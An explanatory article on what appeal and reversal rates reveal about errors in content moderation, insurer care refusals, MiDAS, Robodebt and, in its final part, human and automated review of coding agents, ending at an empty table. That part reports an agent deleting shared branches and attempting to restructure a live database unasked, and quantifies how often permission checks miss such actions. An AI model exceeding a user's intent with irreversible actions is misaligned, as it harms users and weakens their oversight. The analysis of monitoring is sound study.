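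The gap is wider on Instagram than on TikTok. Instagram's reported precision implies an error rate of 3%, but it reversed more than 6% of its actions on either count. New evidence from users probably explains little of this, because the Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain their case or attach documents. Meta denied breaching the Act, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If the Commission was right, when Meta's reviewers reversed a decision, they usually had the same material as before. Account complaints and rejected reports could still explain the gap.

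On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Meta will add a text box to its complaint form and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). This should help users with good cases, but it will also make Meta's overturn rates harder to interpret, since a rise could come from better evidence rather than worse removal decisions.

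### Outside bodies, and wins by default

Few people take a dispute beyond the platform. Very large platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and out-of-court bodies received 14,989 disputes, roughly one for every 1,800 rejections. By Maynard's count, 85.5% of the 7,770 decided disputes went against the platform.

That percentage makes platforms look far worse than the Commission's 52% for the previous half-year. Default rulings may explain the difference. Appeals Centre Europe can issue one when a platform hasn't sent it the disputed content within 30 days. From April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre made about 10,300 decisions, of which 7,378 were default rulings, according to its *Transparency Report*. Users won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of the 2,907 in which the Centre saw the content.

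| Type of dispute | Default rulings | Judged on the content | Platform overturned, of those judged on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

For posts that users say were wrongly removed, the relevant reversal rate is 52%, based on fewer than 600 cases. The rate is similar for Facebook (55%), TikTok (49%) and Instagram (47%). People who persist after a platform rejects their complaint presumably have stronger cases than most, so the rate doesn't apply to removals in general. But it does show that the platforms' own reviewers reject many complaints that an outsider applying the same rules would grant.

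A default ruling gives no such evidence. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, so the rest of the suspensions went unexamined. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content. YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, as The Sun Malaysia reported in *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube later reached a data-sharing agreement and began sending content.

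The Centre's newest figures cover October 2025 to September 2026. It received 43,000 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in about three-quarters of the cases where it could review the content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That rate rose from 59%, but fraud and scams had become the largest group of eligible disputes, so the rise does not show that removal decisions got worse. Among more than 1,000 cases of reported scams that platforms had left online, 86% broke the platform's rules, as EconoTimes reported in *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). These were failures to remove content, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly take posts down.

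User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has a similar split. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Two of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success, but their figures on what happens after a ruling are unflattering. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in around 13%. Fewer than 7% of people complaining about Meta's platforms got what they had asked for, compared with 69% at TikTok.

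On Facebook and Instagram, then, a decision can remain in force even after an outside body overturns it, though Meta does reverse the decision in some cases. A Czech photographer complained to the Appeals Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

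Sullivan and colleagues raise a different worry, that the fees reward the bodies for handling many cases rather than for deciding them well. The concern is reasonable because a default ruling is about the quickest decision a body can issue. They call for an empirical study, and until someone does one, overturn rates from these bodies are weak evidence about how platforms perform.

### Good odds, for those who appeal

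People whose posts are removed have good reason to appeal. Filing a complaint is free, and on TikTok and Instagram 40% to 46% of complaints succeed. Platforms reversed 17.7 million decisions in half a year through their own procedures. Courts could not have handled nearly that many cases, and the out-of-court bodies decided fewer than 8,000.

Even so, going by the statements of reasons, between 84% and 96% of the actions on the four platforms went uncontested. That isn't alarming in itself, because a spammer who loses a fake account has little reason to complain, and most of Facebook's statements concern accounts. The concern is wrong actions that nobody contests, which the platforms' own precision figures can help assess.

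On Facebook, an error rate of 4% across 171.8 million actions would mean 6.9 million mistakes. The company reversed about 2 million decisions, so it would have corrected at most 29% of those mistakes and left at least 4.9 million in place. The same calculation for users' content on YouTube gives about 4.1 million mistakes and a correction rate of at most 16%. Both estimates are rough because they apply the precision of automated moderation to all actions. But complaints about rejected reports would lower the true correction rates further.

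Instagram's appeals may correct a much larger share of its mistakes. Its reported precision can't be used to estimate that share, because it implies fewer mistakes than Instagram reversed. Meta's worldwide sample of labelled decisions from the first half of 2026 put Instagram's error rate at about 8%. At that rate, Instagram would have made around 4.5 million mistakes in the EU, and its 3.5 million reversals could have corrected up to 77% of them. The same sample put Facebook's error rate at about 9%, which lowers the maximum share of mistakes its appeals could have caught to 13%.

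The difference between Meta's two platforms comes mainly from how often users complain. Facebook grants 30% of complaints and Instagram 40%, but Instagram users contest more than four times as large a share of actions. Facebook's low contest rate is harmless if the uncontested actions are mostly against spammers. But if many are against ordinary users who didn't understand the notice or gave up on the form, better reviewers would help them little, because their cases never reach a reviewer.

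## Refused care and wrongly claimed debts

Patients whose insurer refuses to pay for care have more at stake than people whose posts are removed, but most don't appeal either. The largest public record comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that contract with Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Almost everyone in these plans needs the insurer's permission in advance for some expensive services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. Insurers call this prior authorization.

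In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 9% of all refusals were reversed at least in part.

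| What happened to the refusal | Number | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | about 3.63 million | 88.5% |
| Appealed, and the insurer changed its decision | about 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Appealed, and the refusal stood | about 91,000 | 2.2% |

These figures barely narrow down the error rate. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. The minimum could be even lower because, as KFF points out, some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. If missing documents explain half of the successful appeals, the minimum falls to under 5%.

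The data also don't show which refusals involved AI. Insurers don't have to report whether software, a nurse or a doctor made the decision, so the 9% is a reversal rate for refusals of every kind. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a bill before Congress that would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. Until such a bill passes, nobody can use these records to compare refusals by machines with refusals by people.

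They can still show how misleading an overturn rate is on its own. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires advance approval for only three groups of services. KFF gives the appeal figures for 2022, and the last column is their product.

| Service in traditional Medicare | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
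| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Medicare's refusals of equipment were the least likely to be reversed, because hardly anyone appealed them. Yet someone who looked only at successful appeals would conclude that Medicare makes its worst decisions about equipment.

Differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. Kaiser Permanente's members appealed 1.6% of refusals in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals, so Kaiser reversed less than 1% of its refusals. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may know in advance what the insurer will approve or may be reluctant to challenge it.

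### An outside reviewer nobody has to ask for

KFF collected figures for 2025 that large insurers had to post on their own websites. The figures cover three markets: Medicare Advantage; Medicaid managed care, in which states pay private plans to cover people on low incomes; and the marketplace set up by the Affordable Care Act (ACA), where people buy their own insurance.

| Market | Standard requests refused | Appeals that succeeded |
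|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| ACA marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 67% was calculated differently from the 80.7% for 2024, so the drop doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers became less willing to reverse their decisions. The new figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. KFF also weighted it by the number of people each plan covers, whereas the older figure counts every appeal equally. Kaiser, which granted only 40% of appeals in 2025, therefore lowers the new average in proportion to its membership, even if its members still hardly ever appeal.

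No one can calculate a reversal rate for 2025 either, because insurers had to publish only percentages. An insurer that reports granting 0% of appeals doesn't have to say whether it received any. Federal officials proposed a rule in 2026 that would require insurers to publish the underlying counts.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no such automatic medical review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this may explain the gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two markets, since an insurer has a reason to look closely at an appeal if an outsider will review any rejection.

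Centene's record fits this explanation. The company granted more than 90% of appeals in Medicare Advantage, 54% in the ACA marketplace and at most 48% in Medicaid. But UnitedHealth granted 81% of appeals in Medicaid, where referral wasn't automatic, and Kaiser granted only 40% in Medicare Advantage, where it was. The three markets also cover different people and treatments. Automatic referral probably makes some difference, but these figures can't show how much.

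Automatic forwarding has a much clearer effect on who gets an outside review. In the ACA marketplace, people denied payment for a claim must request an outside review themselves after the insurer rejects their appeal. In 2024 they made at least 5,881 requests, or 4% of rejected appeals, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. In Medicare Advantage, all rejected appeals go to outside review automatically. The patient doesn't have to do anything, which removes one of the points at which people give up. It doesn't help the much larger group who never file the first appeal.

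### New York's outside reviews

New York publishes the results of outside reviews, broken down by insurer and type of care. Patients can usually get one only after their insurer has refused to pay and then rejected an internal appeal. Independent doctors and other specialists examine the case.

Rahim and colleagues analysed these reviews in a 2026 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Reviewers overturned 38% of the refusals they examined in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, as Healthcare Dive reported. Over the whole period they overturned 46.7% of 51,394 refusals, and 78.4% of those for home healthcare, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

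An independent expert therefore disagreed with the insurer in nearly half of the cases that reached review, even though the insurer had already had a chance to correct itself. This is a serious criticism of insurers' internal appeals, but it is weak evidence about refusals in general, because these patients had persisted through two rejections and the study had no data on everyone else in the state.

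The rise in the overturn rate from 38% to 53% is harder to dismiss, because the number of cases also grew. If more people had appealed and nothing else had changed, you might expect the added cases to be weaker and the rate to fall. Something else probably changed. Insurers may have wrongly refused more care, doctors may have become better at writing appeals, or reviewers may have grown more sympathetic. Rahim and colleagues treat each reversal as correcting a mistaken refusal, but Joseph Dov Bruch, one of the researchers, acknowledged that reviewers may sometimes receive new information.

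The study didn't examine what caused the rise. Insurers' use of algorithms grew over the same years, so AI may be to blame, but this is a guess.

Another study found almost the same overall rate. Reviewers in four states overturned 46% of refusals from 2019 to 2023, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. But about 65% of the study's 51,236 cases came from New York, so the two studies largely count the same reviews.

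### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The best-known figure about AI and refused care comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The suit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million earlier patients, then gives a target discharge date.

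The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care based on these estimates and overrode patients' doctors. It also alleges that the company told staff to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, denies that the tool decides coverage. It told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

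The complaint opens by alleging that UnitedHealth knows the program has "a 90% error rate", a figure that many news stories and social media posts have repeated. The figure comes from an allegation 13 pages later that over 90% of refusals are reversed on internal appeal or by a judge who hears Medicare cases, so it is an overturn rate. Potter (2026) makes the same point in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, even though he is a prominent critic of the insurance industry and generally sympathetic to the suit.

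The evidence for even that overturn rate is weak. The plaintiffs claim it "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. They also allege that when a case reaches a judge, UnitedHealth usually either doesn't contest it or agrees to pay. If so, some of the reversals are like the default rulings against social media platforms, in which nobody examined whether the original decision was right.

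Besides the 90% figure, the complaint cites a figure of about 0.2% for the share of patients who appeal. That figure comes from a KFF study of 2021 claims in the ACA marketplace, which is a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage, KFF found that 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval were appealed, a rate more than fifty times as high. People may appeal at a different rate when an insurer cuts short a stay that has already begun.

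With a 90% overturn rate, the two contest rates give very different results:

| | If 0.2% appeal | If 11.5% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | 0.18% | 10.4% |
| Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | 0.18% | 10.4% |
| Highest possible share of wrong refusals | 99.98% | 98.9% |

The table assumes that every appeal had the right outcome. Even then, the plaintiffs' figures are consistent with true error rates as different as 20% and 90%.

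An error rate for refusals wouldn't measure the program's accuracy, because an insurer can wrongly refuse care even when the program's estimate is right. Suppose nH Predict correctly estimates that patients with a certain injury need 17 days of care on average. If the insurer stops paying for everyone's care on day 17, it wrongly cuts off the patients who need longer. A more accurate average wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake is using an average as a limit.

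The lawsuit's central claim is that UnitedHealth promised that medical professionals would decide each case but let a program decide instead, which could be a breach of contract whatever the program's error rate. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its claims process, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents might eventually allow someone to estimate how many uncontested refusals were wrong.

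In the case against UnitedHealth, the May 2026 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In September the court moved one deadline for experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's case tracker, which runs to September 18, 2026, lists no ruling on whether the patients may sue as a group or on whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

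### Winning one appeal and facing the next refusal

One of the plaintiffs, Glennette Kell, won an appeal and still ended up paying. According to the complaint, Kell fell in August 2023 and badly injured a knee and an artery. Surgeons fixed the leg in place with pins, and a doctor prescribed about three months in a nursing facility. After two weeks, UnitedHealth said it would stop paying.

Kell appealed to KePRO, an independent organisation that reviews such decisions for Medicare. KePRO ruled on September 27 that ending the care was not appropriate. But UnitedHealth had sent a second refusal the day before, covering the period after the first one. After another notice on October 5, Kell appealed again, and KePRO sided with the insurer, although Kell still couldn't walk. Staying in the facility cost Kell about $10,000.

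KePRO may have been right the second time, since a patient's needs can change within two weeks. The complaint alleges that the sequence was deliberate and that UnitedHealth tells staff to issue a new refusal straight after each successful appeal, but nobody has yet proved this. Whatever the motive, reviewers such as KePRO can restore one patient's benefits but can't order an insurer to change how it uses a program, so the next patient gets a decision made in the same way.

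To find out how many other people such a program harms, someone would have to reopen the cases that nobody appealed. Michigan did this for tens of thousands of people.

### Michigan's re-review of people who never appealed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS could identify a suspicious claim, find the person guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without staff involvement. The agency stopped making findings this way in August 2015 and later agreed in a federal lawsuit to keep the change, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

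Ending the practice did not help people who had already been found guilty. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that in 2016 the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, re-examined the findings in 22,427 cases the computer had handled alone and concluded that 20,965 of them involved no fraud. After pressure from the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, the agency also took up about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part.

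| Findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Identified by the computer, with some staff involvement (by May 2017) | about 14,000 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases in which the person had not appealed (August 2017) | more than 62,000 | about 70% |

The 44% is an interim figure from FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017), published when the agency had reviewed about half of the second group. The final count, from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), includes about 12,000 more cases than the first two groups together, so it doesn't give a final rate for cases with staff involvement. If the count includes all the computer-only cases, the agency reversed about 58% of the others, which suggests that it reversed more than 44% of the cases it reviewed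 later.

Human review may not explain all of the drop from 93% to 44%, because the two groups differed in other ways. Staff had also been in contact with claimants in the second group, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Claimants who answer questions can correct misunderstandings, whether staff or a computer reads the answers. The computer may also have sent staff different kinds of cases from those it decided alone.

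The 44% also doesn't measure how often staff caught false accusations. If staff looked at a suspicious claim and dropped it, there was no fraud finding for the agency to review. The figure is the share of accusations the agency later withdrew, out of those that got past staff. Staff may have stopped many false accusations, but they also let thousands through. This should worry anyone who treats a person's involvement as evidence that a decision is sound.

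The 70% reversal rate is much closer to an error rate than any of the insurers' figures, because it covers people who didn't appeal. Someone looking only at appeals would have seen 62,000 people accept a fraud penalty, but the agency later decided that about 44,000 of them should never have received one. The agency made that decision under political and legal pressure, so it may have given people the benefit of the doubt. Even if a quarter of the reversals were too generous, more than half of the fraud findings would still have been wrong.

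The agency could have learned this much sooner, and at little cost, by auditing a random sample of uncontested findings. If 70% of them are wrong, an audit of just 50 would typically put the share between 57% and 83%, which is precise enough to justify switching the system off. Meanwhile, a state fund that holds penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* links this growth partly to MiDAS.

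The refunds came to $20.8 million. The agency finished its review in August 2017, almost four years after the first accusations made using MiDAS.

### How averaging created debts in Australia

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. It compared the earnings they had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records showed only a total for the year, so the government divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

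An invented example shows how this creates a debt. A student works for 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each, and claims no benefits. For the other 13, the student has no work and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar the student earns above $200 in that fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
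| Benefit paid | $0 | $600 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | not claimed | $200 |

The student earned $26,000 over the year, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. That income would reduce the benefit by $400, to $200. The scheme therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights, and the government demands $5,200, although the student owes nothing.

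The error comes from assuming that earnings were the same all year; the numbers in the records and the arithmetic are correct. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage but fails for casual workers. It fails for students in particular because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide, as the welfare researcher Peter Whiteford explained on Austaxpolicy. Casual workers and students also often need benefits for only part of the year.

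Checking whether staff had followed the scheme's instructions would not have revealed the problem, because staff could follow them perfectly and still demand money nobody owed. To find the error, someone had to compare the instructions with the law.

### Why the tribunal's rulings didn't stop Robodebt

From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard challenges to Australian government decisions, questioned the legal basis of income averaging in a series of cases, according to Bill Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten was the minister responsible for government services when he gave this account, and his party had been in opposition during the scheme. His account agrees with that of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on Robodebt in 2023.

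The people who brought those cases won, but each ruling settled only one person's debt and did not force the Department of Human Services to change anything else. The department went on averaging other people's incomes. The Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", The Canberra Times reported in *Like reading your own obituary*.

The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought the rulings were wrong. That would have made the cases public, along with whatever the second tier decided about averaging. It didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished, and people who received the same kind of demand had no easy way to learn that others had beaten it. UnitedHealth allegedly uses a similar tactic, also avoiding a broader ruling, by giving up before a case reaches the highest level of Medicare appeals.

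Losing every appeal can also cost a department little. Suppose it sends the false $5,200 demand to 1,000 people. Only 50 of them appeal, and all 50 win. The overturn rate is 100%, but the department cancels only $260,000 of debt and continues to claim $4.94 million that nobody owes. As long as it treats each loss as a single mistake, it has little financial reason to abandon the rule.

The lesson of both Robodebt and MiDAS is that reversing decisions one at a time corrects the cases people bring but can leave in place whatever produced them. Michigan's 62,000 people had their cases reviewed again only because the agency reopened them without waiting for appeals. Robodebt's victims received a large settlement after the law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action on behalf of everyone affected, as Community Legal Centres Australia recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic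 injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The same problem occurred on a much smaller scale with the police cartoon on Facebook, which stayed in the bank despite 210 successful appeals.

An organisation that wants appeals to correct its rules has to find out, each time it loses one, what caused the error and who else it affected. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the department's attention, and another for publishing the tribunal's social security decisions. Publication looks more useful, because the department already knew it was losing and carried on, so better internal reporting might have changed nothing. Published rulings would have reached welfare lawyers, journalists and other people who were sent debt demands.

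## Approving and undoing the work of coding agents

Coding agents usually need a reviewer's approval for their work, whereas people who received a Robodebt demand had to object after the fact. Because every proposal goes to a reviewer automatically, the contest rate is 100% and the overturn rate equals the reversal rate. The effectiveness of the review then depends on the reviewer's attention.

People can review a coding agent's work while the agent is running and after it has finished. During the work, the agent may need to run a command, for example to install software or delete a folder. A permission prompt shows the command to the user, who approves or refuses it. When the agent has finished, it submits its work as a pull request, a set of edits proposed for a project's shared code. Other developers can read the edits, comment and ask for changes, then either merge the pull request into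 the shared code or close it. This routine spread after GitHub launched in 2008, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Before that, programmers reviewed each other's code in formal inspection meetings and on mailing lists.

A user may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, often in the middle of other work. Pull requests are fewer and larger, and mistakes in them are usually easier to undo.

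### What a revert can undo

Programmers keep their code in a version control system, usually Git, which records each saved set of edits as a "commit". A revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one by restoring the lines the earlier commit deleted and deleting the lines it added. The earlier commit stays in the project's history, but the current code no longer contains its changes.

A revert restores only text. If an agent deletes customer records from a live database, reverting its code won't bring them back, so the company needs a backup. If an agent publishes a password along with the code, a revert removes it from the latest version but not from the history or from copies other people have downloaded, so the company has to change the password. Some commands also damage the version history itself or discard uncommitted edits.

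Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product built around this difference. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because people can review those edits through version control. The check covers actions such as shell commands and changes outside the project. Anthropic's log of past incidents shows why these actions need a check. Claude once deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and another time it tried to restructure a live database.

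### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate can't show it, because most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too.

Suppose two developers each answer 10,000 approval prompts, 100 of which are for dangerous commands. One reads every command and refuses all the dangerous ones, plus 200 that are harmless but unnecessary. The other refuses 300 prompts at random.

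| | Careful developer | Random developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmless commands refused | 200 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

An approval rate becomes informative once you know how many commands deserved refusal, because nobody can catch more dangerous commands than they refuse:

> catch rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ error rate

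Someone who refused 3% of commands could have caught at most half of the dangerous ones if 6% were dangerous, but could have caught all of them if only 1% were. Anthropic hasn't published the share of prompts that users ought to refuse.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, a much higher rate than for commands. This is some evidence that people read plans more closely. But a user can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the task differently, so a larger share of plans than of commands probably deserves rejection.

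The 97% figure also excludes commands that never trigger a prompt. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off entirely. People also rely on prompts less as they gain experience. According to another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, experienced users now let the agent act without prior approval, which is fine for edits they can revert but much riskier for everything else.

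### One dangerous prompt among the ordinary ones

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. Planted errors like this one also work for other kinds of review.

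The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

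Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, an increase of less than one percentage point. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

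Testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands during a session, going from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even early on, before fatigue had much time to build up, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

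The experiment has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, because prompts slow users down. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier. The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate for developers in general, but only a very large correction would bring it near 89%.

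The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. That is a large risk for someone who runs an agent all day.

### What the automated check gets wrong

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the experiment, so the 89% means little without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its staff's use of Claude Code, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

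It gets the rate this low by checking in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, makes a yes-or-no decision. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before making a final decision. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the fast filter missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

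In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Users can often judge this better than software, since they know what they meant. The experiment with paid testers hardly tested this advantage, because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they wanted.

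People could still contribute by reviewing only the actions that a check blocks. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, a check with these error rates would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. The reviewer would get about 48 requests instead of 10,000. Five in six would be false alarms, but someone might actually read 48. Auto mode is close to this design, except that the agent usually looks for a safer route before asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

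### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The harm scale ran from 0, for fully reversible actions like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

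Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

This supports the experiment's finding, but it is much weaker evidence because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 300 auto mode sessions. Then serious unrequested harm would occur in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 8 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look worse. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates needed to make this comparison.

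Users also choose which mode to work in. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three corporate customers, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because they involve more dangerous work.

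These customers' choices are still sensible. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when the agent comments on a colleague's pull request. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Both keep manual approval for actions they can't easily undo. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

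The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but it doesn't show that careful review of a few important actions is useless. Pull requests are supposed to get that kind of review.

### How often developers refuse an agent's finished work

Developers merge most pull requests from agents, but they usually merge a larger share of those from people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), an early comparison on GitHub, found that developers accepted 83.8% of pull requests from agents and 91.0% of those from people. In March 2026, Stephen Toub of Microsoft published figures for GitHub's Copilot coding agent on dotnet/runtime, the core of Microsoft's .NET platform. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five projects in which almost all the pull requests from agents came from Devin, a coding agent that works largely unsupervised.

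| Projects | Agent pull requests merged | Human pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
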